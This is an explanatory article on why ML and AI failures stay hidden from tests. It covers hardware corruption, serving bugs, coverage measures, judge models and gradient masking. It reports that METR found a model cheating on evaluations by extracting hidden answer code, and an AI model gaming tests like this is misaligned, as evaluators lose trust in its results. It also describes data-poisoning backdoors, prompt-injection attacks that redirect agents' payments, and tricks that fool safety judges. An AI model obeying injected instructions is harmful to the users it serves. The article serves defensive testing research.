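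TrainCheck typically slows training by less than 2%. Fewer than 2% of the rules it inferred from five or six programs raised false alarms on similar programs without known bugs. Developers can still have a lot of reports to read. For one user's faulty program, the tool reported 100 violations, of which only 52 were genuine. It also works only on Python code and can't track programs that a compiler has optimised, even though compilers also cause silent errors, which *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) describes as critical but understudied.

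### Hardware

A correct program can also produce wrong weights because of *silent data corruption*, in which a chip miscalculates without reporting an error. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei et al., 2025) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions to such corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3, and that Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. These figures can include only corruption that somebody noticed.

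Ma and colleagues obtained 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's hardware tests. They paired each with a healthy server and trained identical models on both. A compiler fixed the order of every operation, so healthy servers gave exactly the same results and any difference had to come from the faulty hardware.

In a single step, the error in the gradient was at most 5.1% of the size of the true gradient. When the researchers trained models from scratch, the loss on the faulty servers was nearly identical to the loss on the healthy ones, but the weights drifted steadily apart. One server made no errors for 450 steps, and then its weights also began to drift quickly. The weights drifted at about the same speed on most servers, even though some servers made far more errors than others. The researchers concluded that a hardware error mainly pushes training onto a different path, and that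 the shape of the training problem then drives the two models apart.

Training that follows a different path doesn't necessarily produce a worse model. Ma and colleagues also *fine-tuned* an existing model on the faulty servers, that is, trained it further for particular tasks, and most of the resulting models scored about as well as models from healthy hardware. But one model's loss jumped near the end of training on a set of reading questions, and the finished model got every test question wrong. The same server produced normal models for mathematics and science questions. Each model in these experiments ran entirely on one faulty server, so the effects are probably easier to see than in a large training run where one server among thousands is faulty.

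Finding a defective chip is difficult because the defect may cause errors only on certain data. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 defective GPUs from a large training cluster. In their experience, the standard test programs miss more than 60% of defective devices, and GPUs that pass general stress tests often fail on specific training data. Their tool therefore replays the exact computation and data that triggered a failure. It has handled 40 incidents at ByteDance.

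Ma and colleagues tried adding checksums to the calculations, but these didn't detect the errors reliably. They suggest repeating part of each training step on a spare machine and comparing the results. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) propose a check that needs less computation. It looks for signs of a harmful update and repeats the latest step when it finds them. This worked on models with up to 1.3 billion weights. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that errors in the calculation that produces the model's predictions did lasting damage when they occurred in the part that determines how strongly each piece of text influences the others. Their protection repeats that part and monitors others, which adds between 1.65% and 6.76% to the running time.

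### Serving code

A fault in the software that runs a trained model for users can change the model's answers even though its weights are correct. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults affecting its language model, Claude.

The first began on 5 August 2025, when the service sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer texts. This initially affected 0.8% of the model's requests. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some users got many bad answers in a row because the service tended to send follow-up messages to the same server.

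The second fault was a wrong setting that occasionally gave high probabilities to pieces of text that should almost never appear. Some users who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and others got obvious syntax errors in code.

The third came from a compiler bug. To choose the next piece of text, the service used a fast, approximate method to find the most probable candidates, and the bug sometimes made this method return completely wrong results. A workaround that engineers had added for a related problem in December 2024 had been hiding the bug. They removed it in late August because they believed they had fixed the cause. The bug then appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

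Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their reports from normal variation in feedback. Its evaluations didn't show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis by limiting engineers' access to users' conversations, especially ones that users hadn't submitted as feedback. Engineers therefore often couldn't examine the bad answers.

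A fault that affects only some requests can be hard to detect from an average score. Suppose a model answers 80% of test questions correctly, and a fault lowers its accuracy to 60% on the requests it affects. If the fault affects 0.8% of requests, the overall score falls by roughly 0.16 percentage points. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 points. If the fault affects 16% of requests, the score falls by 3.2 points, but the test would detect this only if it ran on the affected servers. Anthropic has since built more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve users.

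Anthropic describes the damage as lower quality, not as a security problem. But security testers face the same difficulty if they test a model on different servers from the ones its users reach.

### Wrong answers that look right

Nobody can specify, pixel by pixel, which images show a handwritten 7. Training examples give the right answer for a limited number of images, and for the rest there is no complete specification to check the model's output against.

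Voas and Miller's domain/range ratio also helps to explain why errors inside a model are hard to see. They proposed it for ordinary programs and did not test it on neural networks, so applying it here is an inference. A 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image with 256 shades per pixel can take about 10^1888 forms, and a digit classifier reduces all of these to ten labels. Nearly all the possible images are meaningless noise, so the ratio exaggerates the difficulty, but many internal errors will still leave the label unchanged. When an error does change the label, the output is still a digit, and nothing about it indicates that it is wrong.

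Developers can't easily follow Voas and Miller's advice to keep such modules small and simple, because the whole network helps reduce the image to a label.

The ratio is much lower for a language model, which can produce a vast number of texts. An internal error can easily change the wording of an answer, but many wordings are acceptable, so a reader who sees only the changed answer may have no way to tell that anything went wrong. In terms of the earlier calculation, propagation is more likely but oracle coverage is lower. Among the Claude faults, a Thai word in an English answer was easy to spot, but an answer from a wrongly configured server might only be less good, which is harder to notice.

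Test scores discard information too. As a baseline for their hardware experiment, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a model twice on healthy hardware, using the same data in a different order. The two versions scored 37.2% and 38.8% on a set of mathematics questions, but gave different answers to 57% of them. An overall refusal rate could hide a security problem in the same way. The rate would stay the same if an update made a model answer some harmful requests it used to refuse, and refuse an equal number it used to answer.

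### Backdoors

Some failures stay hidden because they occur only in response to a specific input. A *backdoor* is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular *trigger*, such as an unusual phrase. An attacker can plant one by *poisoning* the training data, for example by adding documents in which the unwanted behaviour always follows the trigger. The model learns this association like any other pattern. Without the trigger it behaves normally, so ordinary tests can easily miss the backdoor.

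Language models learn largely from text on the public web, where attackers can publish their own documents. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested that assumption.

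The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They trained every size on about 20 *tokens* (pieces of text) per weight, a standard amount, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data and ran every combination three times, which gave 72 models. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary document, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger.

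To detect this, the researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and compared the results by *perplexity*, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. An increase of more than 50 meant that the text had become noticeably worse. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500 the increase was above 200 at every model size.

The 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it. Within the range tested, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data.

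The researchers chose gibberish, a fairly harmless behaviour, because they could measure it without further training. They found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger and did about as well on standard tests as a model without the backdoor.

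It also refused when the researchers used a phrase that resembled the trigger, so a near miss may give testers no hint that they are close. Finding a trigger of ten random lower-case letters would take more than 2,000 years on average at a thousand random tests a second, the rate assumed earlier for the 32-bit fault.

The experiments don't show that an attacker could backdoor a commercial model with 250 web pages. Companies train their models further before release, partly to make them safe, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from the initial training would survive the later training. In another experiment, they planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it. More complicated behaviours might also need more poisoned documents. The researchers suggest filtering the data and searching the finished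 model for backdoors. However, other researchers have proved that no practical test of inputs and outputs can find certain specially constructed backdoors.

### Measuring what a test has exercised

In an ordinary program, a backdoor might be a branch of code that runs only when the program receives a certain password. A coverage tool records which lines the tests have executed, so it would show that no test had reached that branch. Neural networks don't usually have a separate branch for each behaviour. Nearly every input passes through the same multiplications, so a few tests can execute almost all the code without triggering a backdoor.

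Pei and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, proposed *neuron coverage* as a substitute. A neuron is a unit of the network that computes one activation, and a test covers it if the activation exceeds a chosen threshold:

neuron coverage = neurons that exceed the threshold in at least one test ÷ all neurons

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) treats neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that a set of tests activates, as the equivalent of measuring which statements of a program the tests have run. DeepXplore generated tests by searching for inputs that activated more neurons and made several networks disagree. Together, the 10,000 test images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, activated 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks, which suggested that tests were leaving much of a network unexercised.

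Other researchers soon found that high coverage could be easy to reach. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered almost every neuron, and reports finding unusual behaviour even after coverage had reached 100%. These results probably differ from the MNIST figures because the networks and thresholds were different. This dependence on the threshold is a weakness, since a tester can raise the score by lowering it. Covering every neuron also leaves most combinations of neurons untested. If each neuron is either above or below the threshold, 100 neurons have about 10^30 possible patterns, but a single input that activated all 100 neurons would give 100% coverage.

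*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) questions the early evidence in favour of coverage. Researchers had found many faults while increasing coverage, but they were often also searching for *adversarial examples*, inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. The paper argues that this search, rather than the high coverage, probably exposed the faults.

In *Is neuron coverage a meaningful measure for testing deep neural networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested the idea more directly. They modified two existing methods of generating adversarial examples to also increase neuron coverage. In most of their experiments, higher coverage went with fewer detected defects and less natural inputs. The tests also led the model to predict a narrower range of labels. They concluded that increasing neuron coverage may not be a meaningful goal when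 generating tests.

*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) reviews the many other measures researchers have since proposed. Some divide each neuron's range of activations into sections and count how many the tests reach. *Surprise coverage* compares the activations in a test with those from the training data. Others follow paths through the network or look for causal relations between neurons. *Input domain coverage* ignores the neurons and measures how many combinations of input features the tests include. Kim and colleagues say it correlates strongly with finding faults.

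They mainly examine Neural Coverage (NLC), a 2023 measure that had outperformed earlier ones in its developers' experiments. NLC has no threshold. It measures how widely the activations in each layer vary and how they vary together. For a single neuron, it equals the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Kim and colleagues show that adding tests can lower NLC, even though the original tests are still included. If two tests produce activations of +10 and −10, NLC is 100. Adding two tests with activations of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

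NLC's developers proposed counting only the tests that raise the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. If the +5 and −5 tests come first, the final score is 62.5, and if the +10 and −10 tests come first, it is 100. In experiments on real networks, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't express it as a percentage of the work done. Kim and colleagues accept that NLC can help a program generate more varied tests, but developers can't use it to judge when they have tested enough.

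## Deciding whether an output is a security failure

Coverage measures don't help a tester decide whether an answer was acceptable. Without a complete specification, testers rely on partial oracles, checks that each detect some kinds of failure. Some compare answers with each other, while others check what an agent changed or look for a leaked secret. For other failures, a person or a second model has to read the answer and judge it.

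### Comparing answers

Metamorphic relations, which can test a website without a list of who may see what, also work for models. A tester gives the model two versions of a request that mean the same thing. If the model refuses a plain request for malware but fulfils it when the tester presents it as part of a story, at least one of the two answers is wrong. The test misses a model that fulfils both versions. Answers vary from run to run, so a single mismatch may be chance. The tester therefore has to run each version many times and compare how often the model refuses.

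A tester can also give one input to several models and treat disagreement as a warning, as DeepXplore did with its networks. This fails when the models share a weakness. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared people's verdicts with those of four models that researchers use to detect harmful text. For several kinds of harmful request, the models were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. When three of them misjudged an answer, the fourth was much less accurate than usual, and in one case it was right only 17% of the time. If the models' errors were independent, its accuracy would not have dropped. Agreement is therefore weak evidence that an answer is safe, though disagreement can still help testers choose which answers people should check.

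### Checking what an agent did

An agent's actions leave effects that a program can check without interpreting any text. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, used this to test agents against *prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. AgentDojo simulates a bank, a travel agency, an office workspace and the messaging service Slack. In one test, the user asks the agent to pay a bill saved in a file, and the attacker wants it to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The test proceeds as follows:

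1. The framework fills the simulated bank with harmless data and puts the attacker's instruction somewhere an outsider could realistically have written it, such as in the text of a bill.
2. The agent works on the user's request. Each tool it calls reads or changes the simulated bank's records.
3. One short program checks whether the agent completed the user's task, and another checks whether it achieved the attacker's goal. They can compare the records before and after the run.

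The agent's final message may mention only the bill, but a transfer to the attacker would still appear in the records. Debenedetti and colleagues chose to check the records rather than use a judge model because an injected instruction that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

The first version of AgentDojo paired 97 user tasks with the attackers' goals to make 629 security tests. The models solved less than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. Attacks succeeded against the best agents in less than 25% of the tests, and in 8% after the researchers added a detector for injections. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's instructions even when they tried. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo also gives the agent the attacker's task as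 an ordinary request, to help distinguish resistance from inability. If the agent can't do the task when asked directly, its failure under attack isn't evidence of security.

The accuracy of a check on the environment depends on the rule it applies. AgentDojo counts an attack as successful only if the agent completes the attacker's goal with the right details. *Render Before Reading* (2026) notes that an agent that tries to obey the attacker but sends the money to the wrong account therefore passes the security test. The same paper reports trials in which no attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded. The records showed that the agent often put off financial actions because it thought it needed more information, so the researchers instructed it to act without asking. In WASP, a 2025 test of agents that browse the web, attacks partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases. WASP's developers described much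 of the remaining protection as "security by incompetence", according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026).

A rule can also be too broad. Agent Security Bench, another set of injection tests, counts any use of certain tools as a successful attack, although some of these tools are harmless. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) tested a filter that removes suspicious instructions from what an agent's tools return. It cut the attack success rate to zero on AgentDojo but only to 16% on Agent Security Bench, and they attribute the remaining successes to this rule. They had a reason to blame the benchmark because the filter was their own, but the rule does make a score of zero hard to interpret.

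The simulation also limits what the check can detect. *Bad Memory* (2026) notes that AgentDojo follows an agent through a single task. An attacker might instead get an instruction into the agent's long-term memory, where it has no effect until a later session. A check at the end of the first session would find no unauthorised transfer.

AgentDojo has grown since 2024 to 949 tests in version 1.2.1, according to *SecOPD* (2026), and all the additions are in the workspace suite. Newer benchmarks keep its method but use harder tasks. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan in response to what it reads. A defence can therefore score well by making the agent follow its first plan and ignore everything else. AgentDyn has 560 tests and 60 tasks, all of which require replanning. The material the agent reads includes helpful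 instructions, such as a request to log in before paying, as well as malicious ones. The average task takes 7.1 steps, compared with about 3.5 in AgentDojo.

*AutoDojo* (2026), which generates tests, also runs on AgentDyn's tasks. It notes that when Li and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDyn, they recorded no successful attacks but also no completed tasks. CaMeL is a defence that turns the user's request into a fixed program, and the attack rate alone would make it look perfect. *MetaPI* (2026) builds injection tests from existing agent benchmarks. *SecPO* (2026) tests one defence on three benchmarks, AgentDojo, AgentDyn and DTaP, so its results depend less on any single set of rules.

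### Planted secrets

One of the attackers' goals in AgentDojo is to have the agent email a security code to the attacker. The tester knows the code and where it belongs, so finding it in an email to the attacker proves a leak, and no one has to judge the email's wording. A random six-digit code has a one in a million chance of matching a guess, and a long enough string makes an accidental match practically impossible.

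The reverse inference, that an agent kept the code secret because the code doesn't appear in its output, is much weaker. A search for the exact code would miss an agent that spelled it out in words or encoded it, and the test covers only this one secret. Debenedetti and colleagues found that attacks rarely succeeded when the goal was as obviously sensitive as emailing an authentication code. A model that protects such a code may still reveal an ordinary document, so testers should probably plant mundane-looking secrets as well. Testers can also put secrets in a model's training data to check whether the model memorises them.

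### Human review

Many failures leave no evidence such as an unauthorised transfer or leaked code. If a model explains how to make a weapon, the explanation is the failure, and someone has to read it. People can apply a written policy to an answer or to the record of an agent's actions, and can notice problems that no automatic check was designed to catch. But they are slow and disagree about borderline cases.

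For *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts independently labelled 270 responses. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.692. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so 0.692 is good but leaves many responses in dispute. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two raters could put ambiguous or partial answers in a middle category. After they settled their disagreements, 108 of the 240 answers were still in that category. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which automatic judges disagreed, so the share would be smaller in an ordinary sample, but testers need the most help with answers like these.

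The policy also affects the result. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, labellers rated answers from 1 to 5 by how far the model complied with a harmful request, and the researchers counted scores of 3 ("partial compliance") and above as harmful. The content did not have to work, so malicious code could count even if it would never run. This is a sensible way to measure willingness to help, but a tester measuring actual danger could get a much lower failure rate from the same answers.

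### Judge models and how to correct them

A large safety test can produce more answers than people can read, so testers often use a *judge*, a second model that receives each request and answer and classifies the answer as acceptable or a failure. Two probabilities describe how reliable a judge is. Its *sensitivity*, which is the same as oracle coverage, is the probability that it flags a real failure. Its *specificity* is the probability that it passes an acceptable answer.

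The share of answers that a judge flags includes the failures it catches and its false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for judge models:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

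Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98 flags 3% of a model's answers:

true rate = (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 ÷ 0.78 ≈ 0.013

The true failure rate is about 1.3%, less than half the observed rate. Of 10,000 answers, about 128 are failures. The judge flags 103 of them, along with 197 of the 9,872 acceptable answers. Two thirds of its 300 reports are false alarms, even though it correctly classifies 98% of acceptable answers.

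When failures are rare, the correction depends heavily on the specificity. With a specificity of 0.99 instead of 0.98, the corrected rate would be 2.5%. With 0.97 it would be zero, and with 0.96 it would be negative, which would show that at least one of the estimates was wrong. To estimate specificity, people have to label a sample of answers and compare their labels with the judge's. If the judge flags 4 of 200 acceptable answers, the estimate is 0.98, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.95 to 0.99. The uncertainty in specificity alone would allow a true failure rate anywhere between zero and almost 3%.

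Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that accounts for both this uncertainty and the uncertainty from the test itself. They also suggest labelling a small pilot sample first to decide how many answers of each kind to label. In the example, nearly all the extra labels should go to acceptable answers, because errors in the estimated sensitivity hardly affect a rate near 1%.

An uncorrected rate can also be too low. Lee and colleagues show that the direction of the error depends on the true rate. For the judge in the example, the uncorrected rate is too high when the true failure rate is below about 9%, because false alarms then outnumber misses, and too low when the true rate is above that.

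The human check in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* is an example of the second case. The paper reports a false negative rate of 9.6% for its judge, but this is 26 missed failures divided by all 270 responses, including the safe ones. The paper's other figures imply that about 194 responses were unsafe, so the judge missed about 13% of the failures. Its sensitivity and specificity were both about 87%. Because most of the responses were unsafe, there were more misses (26) than false alarms (10), so the judge's labels gave a failure rate of 66%, compared with 72% from the human labels.

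### When the judge's error rates change

The correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the test as on the human-labelled sample. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when those rates differ. The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Dividing by a small J magnifies errors in the other numbers, so the correction is least reliable for the least accurate judges.

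Fiedler tested judges that marked two models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for the first model's answers and 0.38 for the second's. Using the same error rates for both models in biology produced a confident estimate that ranked them in the wrong order. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model before comparing them. PPI++, another correction method, which uses human labels for the model being tested, was more stable in his simulations.

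These exam answers were judged for correctness, but safety judges have the same problem. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) studied whether agents behave less safely when they have memories of earlier tasks. Claude Sonnet 3.5 judged 855 pairs of responses, one with memory and one without, and a human annotator checked its verdicts.

| | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses that the judge flagged | 79 | 175 |
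| Unsafe responses that it missed | 4 | 2 |
| Safe responses that it flagged | 35 | 112 |
| Safe responses that it passed | 737 | 566 |

The judge missed very few unsafe responses in either condition, but its false alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 16.5% when the agents had memory. According to the annotator, memory raised the share of unsafe responses from 9.7% to 20.7%. The judge's labels showed a rise from 13.3% to 33.6%, an increase nearly twice as large, and much of it came from the judge's own errors. A tester who had measured the judge's error rates only on responses without memory could not have corrected the judge's figure, because applying those rates lowers the 33.6% only to 32%.

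### Style and attacks on the judge

Comparing related inputs is a good way to test a judge. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 100 model answers, half of them harmful, and had another model rewrite them in different styles. A judge should give the rewritten answer the same verdict if the harmful content is still there. A human annotator's new labels for the rewritten answers matched the original labels almost perfectly. In a separate test, the researchers put harmless text before and after the unchanged harmful content. The table shows the share of harmful answers that each judge missed.

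| Judge | Original answers | Rewritten as stories | Surrounded by harmless text |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| LLaMA Guard | 4% | 2% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 100% |

WildGuard was the most accurate judge on the original answers but the easiest to fool with harmless text. HarmBench's judge resisted that attack, but the share of harmful answers it missed rose from 12% to 94% when the researchers appended a much longer harmless passage. Each percentage comes from only 50 harmful answers, so one answer shifts it by two points, but the largest changes are far too large to be due to chance. Bullet points slightly improved the judges' accuracy. A model that answers in a narrative style could therefore look safer than one that uses lists, even if both comply with the same harmful requests.

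*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports the largest recent check of safety judges. Researchers ran five kinds of attack on four models and collected human labels for 6,642 answers, all of which StrongREJECT, an automatic judge, had flagged as harmful. The human labellers agreed that 1,437 of them (22%) were harmful. (The paper gives 22% as the share that were harmless, which doesn't fit its counts.) On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other judges did only slightly better on average than random guessing.

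That result applies to answers that StrongREJECT had already flagged, rightly or wrongly. The sample left out everything StrongREJECT had passed, including many plain refusals that any judge would probably get right, so safety judges may still be useful on ordinary answers. Flagged answers are common in attack research, however, because an attacker makes many attempts and keeps whatever the judge flags.

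One of the attacks, Best-of-N, makes small random changes to a request and tries it up to 10,000 times. Researchers usually count it as successful if the judge flags any of the answers. Even a good judge will eventually raise a false alarm. If a judge has a specificity of 0.98 and errs independently each time, the chance that it flags at least one of 100 harmless answers is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87

In one comparison in the paper, Best-of-N appeared to be the strongest attack, but it was the weakest after the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of flagged answers that people also rated harmful. They recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first. They also published the 41 requests that judges assess most reliably, on which the judges' average accuracy rose to 70%. Using only those requests makes the score more trustworthy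 but leaves out the harms that are hardest to recognise.

### Rules that decide the result

Replacing the judge with an exact test doesn't remove these problems, because people still have to write the test. SecOPD, a defence against prompt injection, seemed to make a model worse at mathematics. The scoring program marked the defended model wrong on 46 questions that the undefended model had answered correctly. When the researchers read the 46 answers, they found that the program had misread 12 correct ones. Only 4 contained a reasoning error. In most of the others, the model had switched to an unrelated problem or had not finished its final answer.

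SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems, shows the same difficulty on a larger scale. A model receives a description of a bug from a real open-source project and must correct the code. It succeeds if its code passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any faults they reported. The audit found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138 problems.

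In 35.5% of them, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One test required a function named get_annotation, a name that did not appear in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad and checked for features that were not in the description. One problem described a single bug, but its tests covered three. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model had trouble with, not to the whole set. It corresponds to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. A model that solved everything else would score about 84%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. Some models passed nearly impossible tests, apparently because they had seen the solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 such problems, and in one case its reasoning mentioned an unstated parameter that it recalled from the software's release notes. The tests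 could therefore fail a correct solution while passing a model that had memorized the published answer.

Human review had not prevented this, even though three experts had independently checked each problem before OpenAI included it in the set. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. According to NeuronFeed, OpenAI later found serious faults in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public problems.

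The choice of rule can matter even if the tests are sound. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes skilled humans. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code describing the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate work containing code that revealed information about the hidden tests.

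| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the results for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The Decoder reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

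A security tester may count extracting hidden source code as a failure in itself, but a program that checked only whether the final solution passed would record the attempt as a success. METR's usual rule avoids this only when someone detects the cheating, so undetected attempts still raise the score.

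## Defences that block the test instead of the attack

Security testers often attack a model to see whether they can make it fail. If the attack finds nothing, the model may be secure, or the attack may be too weak to find a fault. Some defences stop the usual attack programs from working without fixing the weakness, so the model appears highly secure in tests even though a better attack would break it.

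### How an attack finds an adversarial example

For an image classifier, an adversarial example is an image the model mislabels, though it looks almost the same as one the model classifies correctly. Researchers often let the attacker change each pixel by at most a small amount, ε (epsilon). A common limit is 8/255 of the range from black to white, a change people can hardly see.

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, write the attacker's task as an optimisation problem:

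minimise L(x + δ, t) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

Here x is the original image, δ (delta) is the change, and t is the wrong label the attacker wants. The loss L is low when the model gives the changed image the label t. ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change, for example as the largest change to any pixel. The last condition keeps every pixel between 0 (black) and 1 (white).

Suppose an image has only two pixels, a and b, and a model answers "stop" whenever the score 4a − 3b − 0.4 is above zero. If both pixels are 0.50, the score is 0.10 and the answer is "stop". The gradient of the score is (4, −3), so the attacker can lower the score by making a darker and b lighter. Each step of 0.01 on both pixels lowers it by 0.07. After two steps the score is −0.04 and the answer is no longer "stop". If each pixel may change by up to 0.03, the attacker can take a third step to a = 0.47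 and b = 0.53, where the score is −0.11.

In a real network the gradient changes as the image changes, so the attack program recalculates it after every step. If a step takes the image past the limit, the program moves it back to the nearest permitted point. This method is called *projected gradient descent*, or PGD.

### How a defence hides the gradient

Now suppose the developer rounds each pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.05 before the model uses it. Changing a from 0.50 to 0.51 no longer affects the score, because both values round to 0.50. The gradient is therefore zero, so the attack program has no direction to move in. It returns the original image, and a tester counting successful attacks finds none.

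The adversarial example still exists. The point a = 0.47, b = 0.53 rounds to 0.45 and 0.55, which gives a score of −0.25, so the model is wrong by a wider margin than before. Rounding cancels the two-step attack but gives no protection at the limit of 0.03. An attacker can find the example by calculating the gradient as if the rounding were not there and taking three steps. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) describes the same problem in real image classifiers, where reducing the number of shades puts a staircase function in front of the network.

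*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) explains why a failed attack proves little. A successful attack with a change of 0.03 shows that the smallest harmful change is 0.03 or less. A security guarantee needs a lower limit, a size below which no change can do harm, and no number of failed attacks can provide one. The scoring method CLEVER estimates this limit, but Goodfellow showed that hidden gradients make its estimates too high as well.

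### Nine defences from 2018

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tested nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR, a machine learning conference. The papers claimed, without mathematical proof, that these defences withstand attackers who know the model's weights. Seven of the nine relied on what the researchers called *obfuscated gradients*. New attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partly.

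*Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong, usually because the defence includes an operation like rounding. The attacker runs the model normally to get its output but replaces that operation with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. One of the defences, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel's brightness into a row of ones and zeros. Its developers combined it with *adversarial training*, in which a model learns to label adversarial examples correctly, and reported 80% accuracy under attack. The new attack reduced this to 30%.

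*Stochastic gradients* occur when a defence makes random changes to the input or the network, so that each gradient describes only one random version. An attacker can overcome this by averaging the gradients over many versions. One defence resized and padded each image at random, and its developers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack. They had dismissed a broader attack as "computationally impossible", but averaging reduced the accuracy to zero. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) recommends avoiding randomness where possible, partly because attackers can try again. If a defence independently blocks an attack nine times out of ten, it has about a 12% chance of blocking 20 attempts in a row.

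*Vanishing or exploding gradients* occur when a long chain of calculations shrinks the gradient towards zero or makes it too large to use. PixelDefend, which uses a second network to clean up each image before classification, reported 46% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 9% by approximating the clean-up step.

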